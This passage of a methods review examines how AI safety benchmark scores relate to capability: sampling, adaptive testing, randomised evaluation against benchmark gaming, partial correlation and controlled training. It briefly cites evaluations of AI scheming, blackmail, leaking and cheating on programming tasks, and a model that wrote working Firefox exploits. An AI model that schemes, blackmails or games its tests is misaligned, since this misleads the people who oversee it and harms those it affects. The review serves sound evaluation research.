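Suppose a study draws 12 of the 40, and their correlations average +0.2. With a standard error of 0.10, the 95% interval for the average across all 40 is about zero to +0.4.

This interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks. With 29 independent models, each correlation also has a standard error of about 0.19 from the choice of models. Averaging over 12 benchmarks reduces that error, but by less than if each benchmark tested different models. If the safety scores correlate at 0.3 with one another, the choice of models gives the average a standard error of about 0.11. Combining this with the 0.10 from the choice of benchmarks gives √(0.10² + 0.11²), or about 0.15, which widens the interval to between −0.1 and +0.5.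 That is slightly too wide, because the spread of 0.4 already includes some of the noise from the models.

Such a result would count strongly against the claim that listed safety benchmarks typically correlate with capability at 0.7. It would not establish that the average correlation is above zero, or show how any one benchmark correlates with capability. For example, if the 40 correlations follow a normal curve with an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, about three in ten are negative and about one in ten are above 0.7.

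No published study appears to have drawn both models and safety benchmarks at random to test the correlation between capability and safety scores. The audit by Wang and colleagues comes closest. It used random subsets of models, selection rules that ignored the safety scores, and resampling of developers, but its four benchmarks were not drawn at random. Researchers have more experience with random sampling of questions.

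### Random questions compared with chosen ones

Running 29 models on 12 full benchmarks could require hundreds of thousands of answers, but using 100 questions per benchmark would reduce the total to 34,800. Researchers have therefore compared random subsets of questions with subsets chosen to be informative. They wanted to reproduce the full benchmark's scores with fewer questions, but their results also show when random selection is good enough.

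Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose questions using the answers of three quarters of their models and tested those questions on the remaining quarter, repeating this for 20 different splits. For each test length, they also drew 100 random sets with the same number of questions from each benchmark. The table gives results for three 25-question tests, one for each trait they had identified. The error is the typical difference from the full result, and the last two columns show how well the short test ranked the models.

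| Trait | Error, chosen questions | Error, random questions | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The choice helped substantially for truthfulness and very little for contextual harm. The researchers also tried adaptive testing, in which a program re-estimates a model's ability after each answer and picks the most informative question for that estimate. Ten adaptive questions reproduced scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18–34% less error than ten random ones. The advantage narrowed to 4–21% with 25 questions, and with 50, random questions matched or beat adaptive ones on five of the eight benchmarks.

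One likely reason is that the most informative questions are not a representative sample. They separate models well, but a benchmark's score also depends on all the other questions. A random sample has no such bias, and its noise shrinks as the sample grows. The gain from adaptive testing also varies by benchmark. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), a study of six safety benchmarks, reports that adaptive testing cut the number of questions about a hundredfold on benchmarks whose questions differed greatly in how well they separate models, and by less on those whose questions were similar in this respect.

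Choosing questions by their results can also exaggerate how well they separate models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues divided their models into two halves, picked the 25 questions that best separated the models in the first half, and checked them on the second. Part of the questions' apparent discrimination was due to chance. With the ordinary fitting method, only 28% of the discrimination remained on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. A method that restrains extreme estimates raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

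Results on capability benchmarks are similar. *EffiEval* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) argues that questions should be selected without regard to how well models perform on them. Its method chooses questions that together activate as many internal units as possible in one "indicator" model, so the selection is blind to performance but not random. The paper compares this method with random selection and with tinyBenchmarks, a published set of questions chosen using earlier models' results. The table shows how closely 100 questions chosen by each method reproduced the full ranking of 17 models on tests of mathematics (GSM8K), science (ARC), common sense (HellaSwag) and general knowledge (MMLU).

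| Selection of 100 questions | GSM8K | ARC | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.953 | 0.954 | 0.978 | 0.957 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 0.895 | 0.954 | 0.983 | 0.968 |
| EffiEval | 0.992 | 0.960 | 0.983 | 0.969 |

Wang, Ying and colleagues call random selection "already a strong baseline". They add that its results, which are averages over five draws, may overstate how well a single draw performs.

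The method also shows that a blind rule can produce a skewed sample. With a Llama model as the indicator, 2,082 MMLU questions reproduced the full ranking with a correlation of 0.998. With a Qwen model, the correlation fell to 0.969, below the 0.994 for random questions, and the average error in the scores rose from 0.9 to 10.9 points. The set chosen using the Qwen model had too many easy questions, even though nobody had picked them for their results. For HellaSwag, the researchers replaced the Llama indicator because its safety restrictions had lowered its performance, so that choice was not entirely independent of results.

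Random questions suit a study of the capability correlation because the noise they add weakens the correlation by a known amount. If models' true pass rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 15 points, a correlation of 0.5 weakens to about 0.47 with 100 random questions and to about 0.42 with 25. Selecting questions deliberately may give a more precise score, but it could favour questions that depend on reading skill, for example, and so shift the correlation in an unknown direction. None of these studies measured that shift. They also treat the full benchmark's score as correct, so a short test that passes their checks has the same faults as the full benchmark.

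### Randomised evaluation as an incentive

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes random selection for a different purpose, to discourage developers from improving models only on the tasks a benchmark covers. Even if the exact questions stay secret, a developer who knows that a safety suite tests refusals and privacy has little reason to work on anything else.

Their mathematical model has an evaluator and a developer. Each task f has a social relevance μ(f), such as the share of real use in which it occurs, and the relevances add up to one. The evaluator wants the AI model with the highest average performance weighted by relevance, but knows only some of the tasks. It first announces how it will select tasks and reward performance. The developer then chooses an AI model, and the evaluator selects the tasks and publishes the score only after that choice.

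If the evaluator announces a fixed set that omits some tasks, Truong and colleagues prove that there are always situations in which the developer's best choice is not the best for society. The alternative is to draw one task at random from those the evaluator knows. The developer doesn't know which tasks these are, so it maximises average performance according to its own belief b(f) about what the evaluator might test. The loss to society is then at most

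4B × TV, where TV = ½ Σ|μ(f) − b(f)|

B is the largest possible difference between two models on any task, and TV measures how far the developer's belief is from the true relevances. For example, three tasks might have relevances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while the developer believes they are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. TV is then 0.1, and if B is 50 points, the loss is at most 20 points. This guarantee is loose because the loss can never exceed B anyway, so the formula gives a tighter limit only when TV is below a quarter.

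The arrangement works only if the developer knows about more risks than the evaluator does and thinks the evaluator might test for them. This may be true of a large company with its own private safety tests. A developer that correctly guesses which risks the evaluator will miss has no reason to work on them.

Repeating the evaluation gives information away. If the evaluator draws and reveals k tasks in each round, the developer has seen kt tasks after t rounds. Truong and colleagues show that, for a developer that starts with accurate beliefs about relevance, the loss is at most

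4B × kt / (kt + N)

where N is the number of tasks in existence. The bound stops being informative once kt reaches a third of N. With 400 tasks, this takes 134 rounds at one task per round but only 34 rounds at four. Drawing fewer tasks slows the leak but makes each score noisier, because the variance of an average over k tasks falls roughly in proportion to 1/k.

They propose continually correcting the selection, using incident reports and audits to find neglected tasks. They simulated 200 rounds with 400 tasks based on the results of 48 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The simulated evaluator initially knew 90 tasks, which involved only four of eight underlying skills. Without corrections, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. With regular corrections, the loss rose at first and then fell. The worst combination was revealing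 many tasks and rarely correcting the selection, which the researchers say is how many benchmarks operate by default.

The simulation assumes that developers respond optimally, and nobody has tried the scheme on real ones. The researchers also acknowledge that private tests are harder for outsiders to audit, and that adding new tasks is slow. HELM, a well-known evaluation suite, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

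Leakage matters for any study that repeatedly estimates the correlation between capability and safety, although the proposal itself does not estimate one. If developers of the most capable models are also the best at preparing for familiar safety benchmarks, safety scores will rise with capability on those benchmarks even if the models' behaviour elsewhere does not improve. A draw made after the models' release cannot have influenced their training, but when researchers repeat the study with newer models, they need benchmarks that developers could not have predicted from the earlier draws.

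### What a random draw cannot correct

A random sample reflects the gaps in its sampling frame. Only two of the 210 benchmarks in the review by Yu and colleagues test for entirely unforeseen behaviour, so a random draw of 12 has about one chance in nine of including either. In a hypothetical case, existing benchmarks have an average correlation of +0.2 with capability, and an equal number of tests that nobody has built would average −0.2. The average over all of them is zero, but random samples of the existing ones will centre on +0.2, whatever their size.

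The sampling frame for models has the same weakness, because a random draw from released models preserves any correlation that release decisions created. Random sampling also doesn't remove correlations due to overlap between tests or common causes such as release date. A perfectly conducted study might therefore find an average correlation of +0.6 without showing whether capable models score higher on safety because they behave more safely, came out later or interpret the questions better.

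Random samples can also miss rare, severe failures. If each of 29 models gives dangerous help in one request out of 10,000, a random sample of 500 requests has only about a 5% chance of catching any given model. Most models will have perfect scores, so the test cannot rank them. Even a model that fails ten times as often has about a 61% chance of a perfect score.

Kaur calculates how many requests a benchmark needs for a clean result, meaning no harmful answers, to count as evidence. She compares a model with a harm rate of p to one with half that rate. If p is 1%, a clean result on 138 requests halves the odds that the tested model is the worse one, and a clean result on 458 requests cuts those odds to a tenth. If p is 0.1%, a clean result on 520 requests only multiplies the odds by 0.77. With a budget of 100,000 requests, a clean result can't halve the odds if p is below about 1.4 in 100,000.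 These figures assume that the requests are roughly independent.

A targeted test can do much better. Kaur shows that if an attack succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, one failed attempt provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean requests at the 0.1% harm rate. Her percentages are illustrative, not measurements of a real attack. The attack must also distinguish the two kinds of model, because if it succeeds against 90% of both, a failed attempt provides no evidence of safety.

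### When deliberate selection is better

Some questions can be answered without a representative sample. To refute the claim that every highly capable model is safe, a researcher needs only one highly capable model that behaves dangerously, and should look where one is most likely to be found. Finding one shows that such models exist, but not how common they are.

Deliberate selection can also make an explanation easier to test. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, criticises earlier advice on test materials for focusing on whether results generalise and on using many items, while giving little attention to how to choose them. It puts more weight on making sure that the materials have their effect for the reason the researcher has in mind. For example, 20 pairs of safety questions, with the two questions in each pair differing only in reading difficulty, would be more useful for testing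 whether difficulty causes a correlation with capability than 500 random questions that differ in every respect. The pairs still need to vary in subject, or the result may depend on one odd topic.

Researchers can also choose models deliberately to save money. Suppose capability and safety correlate at 0.3 across a long list of models, and researchers draw equally from the most capable sixth and the least capable sixth. The spread of capability is then more than 50% larger in the sample than in the full list, which raises the correlation to about 0.44. About 38 independent models are enough to detect this correlation, compared with 85 in an ordinary random draw.

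However, 0.44 no longer estimates the correlation across the list. The average gain in safety per point of capability remains correct if the relationship is linear, so the study should report that slope. It could not check for linearity, because it leaves out the middle of the range. The researchers can still draw models at random within each sixth, which prevents them from picking strong models with good safety scores and weak models with bad ones.

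A study can include both random and targeted tests if the analyst reports them separately. A targeted search for cases where models help with weapons might find failures in three models that had perfect scores on the random sample. Adding those failures to the random sample would change the average by an amount that depends on how hard the researchers searched. Reporting them separately identifies the three models that need attention without changing the estimate for the listed benchmarks.

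## Statistical adjustment and controlled comparisons

Random sampling cannot remove a common cause or an overlap between tests. Researchers can instead estimate a third variable's contribution to a correlation and subtract it, or compare models that differ in only one respect.

### Partial correlation

Partial correlation is the correlation left between two scores after removing what a third variable, the control, predicts from both. If r is the correlation between the two scores, and a and b are their correlations with the control, then

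partial correlation = (r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

The product ab is the correlation the control would produce by itself. In the earlier release-date example, a is 0.9, b is 0.7 and r is 0.63, so the partial correlation is zero. If capability and safety had correlated at 0.75 instead, the partial correlation would be 0.12/√(0.19 × 0.51), or 0.39.

### An imperfect control leaves a false remainder

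The formula removes the effect of the control as the analyst measured it, which may not be the whole effect. Suppose two safety scores each correlate at 0.7 with true ability and are otherwise unrelated, so they correlate with each other at 0.49. The analyst adjusts for a capability score with a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of its variance reflects real differences in ability. That score correlates with true ability at √0.7, or 0.84, and with each safety score at 0.7 × 0.84 = 0.59. The partial correlation is

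(0.49 − 0.343) / (1 − 0.343) = 0.22

although it should be zero. The table repeats the calculation for other reliabilities.

| Reliability of the capability score | Its correlation with each safety score | Correlation left after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 |

With a larger panel of 400 independent models, the false remainder of 0.22 would almost always be statistically significant, so an analyst could more easily mistake it for a safety trait that both tests measure.

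An analyst who knows the reliability can correct for it by dividing a and b by its square root before using the formula. Here this gives the right answer, zero. But if the analyst wrongly puts the reliability at 0.6, the result is −0.19, which looks like a trade-off that doesn't exist.

Reliability also measures only random error. Wang and colleagues checked theirs by comparing results from two halves of each benchmark's questions, and got 0.96 for MMLU and 0.97 for GPQA. But both tests measure knowledge, and an agent also needs to plan and use tools. If knowledge correlates at only 0.84 with the ability that two agent safety tests require, adjusting for it leaves the same 0.22, even if the knowledge score has no random error. The researchers piloted a tool-use benchmark but found that its scores depended on strict syntax.

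### When adjustment adds bias

Adjusting for a collider, a variable that both capability and safety affect, creates a correlation between them, just as selecting models by that variable does. Suppose capability and safety are unrelated, and users' overall ratings of the models correlate at 0.6 with each. Adjusting for the ratings gives a partial correlation between capability and safety of (0 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36), or −0.56. An analyst might include the ratings just to be thorough and so find a strong trade-off that doesn't exist.

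A capability score can be partly a collider. If cautious models refuse science questions that look dangerous, their scores depend on caution as well as ability, and adjusting for those scores distorts any comparison that involves caution.

Adjustment can also remove a real effect. Suppose greater capability improves reading comprehension, and better comprehension makes a model follow safety instructions more reliably. If the correlations for these two steps are 0.9 and 0.7, capability and safety correlate at 0.63, and adjusting for comprehension reduces this to zero. The arithmetic is the same as in the release-date example, but here the adjustment removes the process by which capability improves safety. The analyst cannot distinguish the two cases from the correlations alone and has to know which variable influences which. Adjusting for more variables is therefore not automatically safer.

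### What remained after adjusting for knowledge

Wang and colleagues adjusted three safety scores for knowledge and compared them with three outside tests. They ranked the models on each measure, fitted lines to predict the safety ranks and the outside-test ranks from the knowledge ranks, and correlated the residuals. The brackets give 95% intervals from resampling developers.

| Safety score | Customer-service success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
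|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity | −0.09 (−0.62 to +0.41) | +0.37 (−0.16 to +0.74) | −0.11 (−0.73 to +0.56) |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 (−0.28 to +0.62) | +0.28 (−0.30 to +0.57) | +0.21 (−0.36 to +0.67) |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 (−0.79 to +0.23) | +0.13 (−0.39 to +0.59) | +0.72 (+0.17 to +0.97) |

Only the correlation between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance, based on 19 models, has an interval that excludes zero. When the researchers randomly shuffled the leftover ranks, a correlation this strong appeared about five times in 10,000.

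The adjustment probably changed this result very little, since knowledge correlated at only +0.08 with jailbreak resistance. An unmeasured trait could still explain the +0.72 correlation, but its correlations with the two tests would have to multiply to 0.72, for example 0.85 with each. That trait could be a tendency to refuse harmful requests, which both tests are supposed to measure. A tendency to refuse everything is less likely, because AgentHarm scores had almost no correlation (−0.01) with refusals of harmless requests across 17 models. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the +0.72 as evidence that two tests of harmful compliance agree, not as evidence about safety in general.

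Even with statistical adjustment, researchers must choose how to score a test, and that choice can change the correlation they measure. On a common set of 18 models, R-Judge specificity correlated at +0.41 with avoiding blackmail and leaks, while R-Judge recall correlated at −0.46. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, and the first fell to +0.23 when the researchers extended the comparison to 25 models.

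### Why the null result does not show independence

The customer-service column shows no detectable correlation between any of the safety scores and success at ordinary tasks. If models' safety scores were truly unrelated to their usefulness, the safety tests would have passed a check of discriminant validity. But with 18 models, the study can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or stronger, so it would usually miss a moderate one. The interval for AgentHarm extends down to −0.79, which would be a severe trade-off between safety and usefulness.

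To support a claim that the true correlation is close to zero, a study needs a confidence interval that excludes every correlation large enough to matter. If correlations beyond ±0.2 matter, the study would need about 100 independent models, and even then the interval would exclude them only if the estimate were very near zero.

Two real effects can also cancel each other out. AgentHarm counts failed attempts as safe, so incompetent agents score higher there and lower on customer-service tasks. This pushes down the correlation between the two scores and could hide a positive link between usefulness and willingness to refuse. Unusable answers cause a similar problem on InjecAgent. Its adjusted correlation with customer-service success was +0.09 when Wang and colleagues counted those answers as safe and +0.30 when they counted them as successful attacks.

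### Comparing models from one developer

An analyst can compare models from the same company instead of adjusting for differences between companies. This holds constant whatever those models share, such as data sources, training methods and safety policy. The invented panel below shows why this comparison can give a different answer.

| Developer | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 80 |
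| First | 30 | 75 |
| First | 40 | 70 |
| Second | 60 | 95 |
| Second | 70 | 90 |
| Second | 80 | 85 |

Across all six models, capability and safety correlate at +0.63 because the second developer's models are both more capable and safer. Among each developer's own models, the correlation is −1. A customer choosing among all six models could use the positive correlation. The negative one is more relevant to what happens as a company's models become more capable, although it could still reflect changes in safety training between models.

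Comparing only one developer's models narrows the range of capability and shrinks the sample. Suppose capability and safety correlate at 0.6 in a full panel, but one developer's models have only half the spread in capability. The correlation falls to 0.35, and the number of independent models needed to detect it rises from 19 to about 60. OpenAI had the most models in the expanded audit, with eight. With four models, no rank correlation can be significant at the 5% level, because a perfect order in one direction or the other arises by chance 8% of the time.

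An analyst can recover some precision by subtracting each developer's averages from its models' scores and pooling all the models. This assumes that the relationship between capability and safety scores is the same for every developer. In the audit, the sign of that relationship differed between developers, so a pooled figure would have hidden the difference.

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) compared 13 of the company's models on 33 tests of honesty, sycophancy, harmful compliance and similar behaviour. The average rank correlation between two tests was 0.107, and it fell to 0.063 after the researchers adjusted for a capability score based on science, mathematics and programming benchmarks. When they shuffled the original scores at random, 95% of the average correlations fell between −0.019 and +0.029,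 so they concluded that the tests have something in common besides capability.

An imperfect capability score could leave some of this remainder. If ability were all that the tests shared, and it affected them equally, the score's reliability would have to be about 0.44 to leave a remainder of 0.063. An average of three benchmarks is probably more reliable than that, unless it omits much of the relevant ability. A trend over time could also explain the remainder, because the models range from o3 to GPT-5.5 and the later ones may have had more safety training of every kind.

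### Giving every model the same preparation

Some models do well on a benchmark because their training included similar questions. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) removed much of this advantage by giving every model the same extra training before testing it. They trained each of 61 models, with up to 14 billion parameters, separately on practice questions from each of 24 benchmarks, which produced 1,464 new versions. They tested each version on questions it had not practised.

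They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 before the extra training to 0.76 after it. If no models tie, two benchmarks agreed on average on 76% of model pairs before the training and 88% after. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. After the training, one principal component accounted for 86% of the variation in scores.

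The study's benchmarks test language understanding, common sense, general questions, science, mathematics and medicine, but not safety. Zhang and colleagues also excluded six candidate benchmarks because of training problems, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. Excluding benchmarks on which the method worked badly could make it look more effective than it is in general.

Applying the method directly to safety tests would often defeat their purpose. A model trained on a thousand examples of refusing harmful requests would probably refuse more of them, whatever its developer had done before. The resulting ranking would measure how well models can learn to refuse rather than how the released versions behave.

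The method could still help measure capability. Unequal preparation adds error to capability scores, and that error leaves false differences in the safety scores after adjustment. Capability scores from equally prepared models might be a better control, as long as the analyst takes the safety scores from the original versions.

### Changing one part of training

In a controlled training comparison, researchers start with one model and train two versions that differ in a single planned respect, using the same amount of computing power for each. Differences in size, company and release date therefore cannot explain the result.

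Jagadeesh and colleagues ran such an experiment with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. They trained a baseline version on the usual data and another version with 5% of that data replaced by conversations that rewarded beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The version with trait training did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that other researchers or teams had built independently, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for multiple tests, 30 evaluations showed a significant improvement and three a significant decline.

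When the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits, none of ten evaluations improved significantly. Seven of the ten did with the trait rewards, so the rewards mattered more than the subject matter. When the trait conversations covered only health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, so the effect extended beyond the topic used in training.

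The version with trait training also scored higher than the baseline on capability benchmarks, at 76.2% against 71.5% on GPQA and 30.5% against 23.4% on a programming benchmark. Capability and safety would rise together in a table of these two models because the change in training raised both. The experiment shows that the training improved the safety scores, but some of the improvement may have come through greater capability.

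Refusals may also explain some of the gain. On the alignment evaluations, the refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9%. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only prompts that neither version had refused, and found an average gain of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1 across 20 evaluations. But seven of those evaluations measured traits that the training had rewarded. The published figures give an average gain of 0.061 for the other 13. On a test of scheming, the gain was 0.002, which suggests that refusals strongly affect the score on that test. The comparison also selects prompts based on the models' responses, which the training affected.

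The study by Jagadeesh and colleagues illustrates why the baseline has to match. They later trained two models to give bad medical advice and measured how much their behaviour deteriorated on other topics. On one misalignment test, the score of the model with trait training fell by 0.08, while the comparison model's fell by 0.36. However, the comparison model had not gone through reinforcement learning, and the researchers acknowledge that reinforcement learning in general, rather than the trait rewards, could explain the difference.

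#### How did OpenAI choose the evaluations?

The 53 evaluations mix public benchmarks with OpenAI's internal tests, and the paper states no rule for choosing them. For health, it reports the ten "retained" internal evaluations for which both versions had results at the final step, without explaining how many it left out or why. The follow-up experiments use smaller sets, again with no stated selection rule.

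This matters little for whether the training improved results on a particular test, because both versions took the same test, but it matters much more for the claim that the training improves results on over 80% of evaluations. If there had been 20 more evaluations and the trait-trained version had done worse on all of them, the share would have been 60%. Several of the 53 evaluations also measure closely related behaviour, such as cheating on programming tasks, so they are not 53 separate confirmations.

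The improvement also varied with the type of evaluation. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real use of OpenAI's products. The model improved on 14 of them, but by an average of only 3.6 points, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. Real prompts are better evidence about everyday behaviour, so the overall average may overstate the benefit to ordinary users. The published error bars reflect variation between test samples, but not how much the results would vary if OpenAI repeated the training.

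### One model with two levels of safeguards

Safety scores can also change without any change to the model itself. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers learned in training. Fable 5.1 is available to the public and has extra safeguards against misuse in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to approved users.

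Fable 5.1 uses separate programs to detect risky cybersecurity requests. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged requests. The programs intervened consistently in Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, so the company concluded that Fable 5.1 performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on those tests. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off, and in one test the model produced a working attack on known Firefox flaws in 245 of 250 attempts.

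These tests measure dangerous capability, but scores on a safety benchmark that counts working attacks as failures would depend on the same safeguards. More directly, Anthropic found that the model handled harmful requests better on its chat site, where every conversation includes standing safety instructions, than it did without those instructions.

The choice of model version can change the correlation between capability and safety. Suppose safety on a hacking benchmark falls steadily as capability rises across five models, so ρ is −1. The analyst then replaces the most capable model with a version of it whose safeguards block every request in the benchmark. That version moves from last place to first on safety, and ρ becomes zero, although no model's weights have changed.

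An analyst should therefore record the safeguards along with the model's name. Otherwise, a row for Fable 5.1 could combine science answers from the new model with hacking answers from Opus 4.8. The score with safeguards is relevant to a customer, but evaluators need the score without them to find out what someone who got around them could do.

### What each method can establish

The three claims that researchers base on a capability correlation need different evidence.

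| Method | What a safety test measures | How models differ | What causes what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation | Whether two tests agree beyond the ability that the control captures | Whether equally capable models differ in safety | Only if the analyst has measured every common cause well |
| Comparison within a developer | Whether an association depends on differences between companies | How one company's models differ | Excludes stable differences between companies, but not changes over time |
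| Same preparation for every model | Whether unequal preparation affects the scores | How well models perform after equal training | The effect of that training on the rankings |
| Controlled training | Whether the score responds to training aimed at the trait | How the trained versions differ | The effect of the change on the model tested |
| Same model, different safeguards | Whether the score reflects the model or the system around it | How versions of a product differ | The effect of the safeguards |

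None of the experiments described here tests whether making a model more capable changes its safety. Jagadeesh and colleagues changed the training for good conduct and measured capability afterwards. Testing this would require the reverse experiment, which varies only the capability training and measures safety afterwards. Researchers would also have to repeat it with models from several developers, because the effect may depend on a model's existing safety training.
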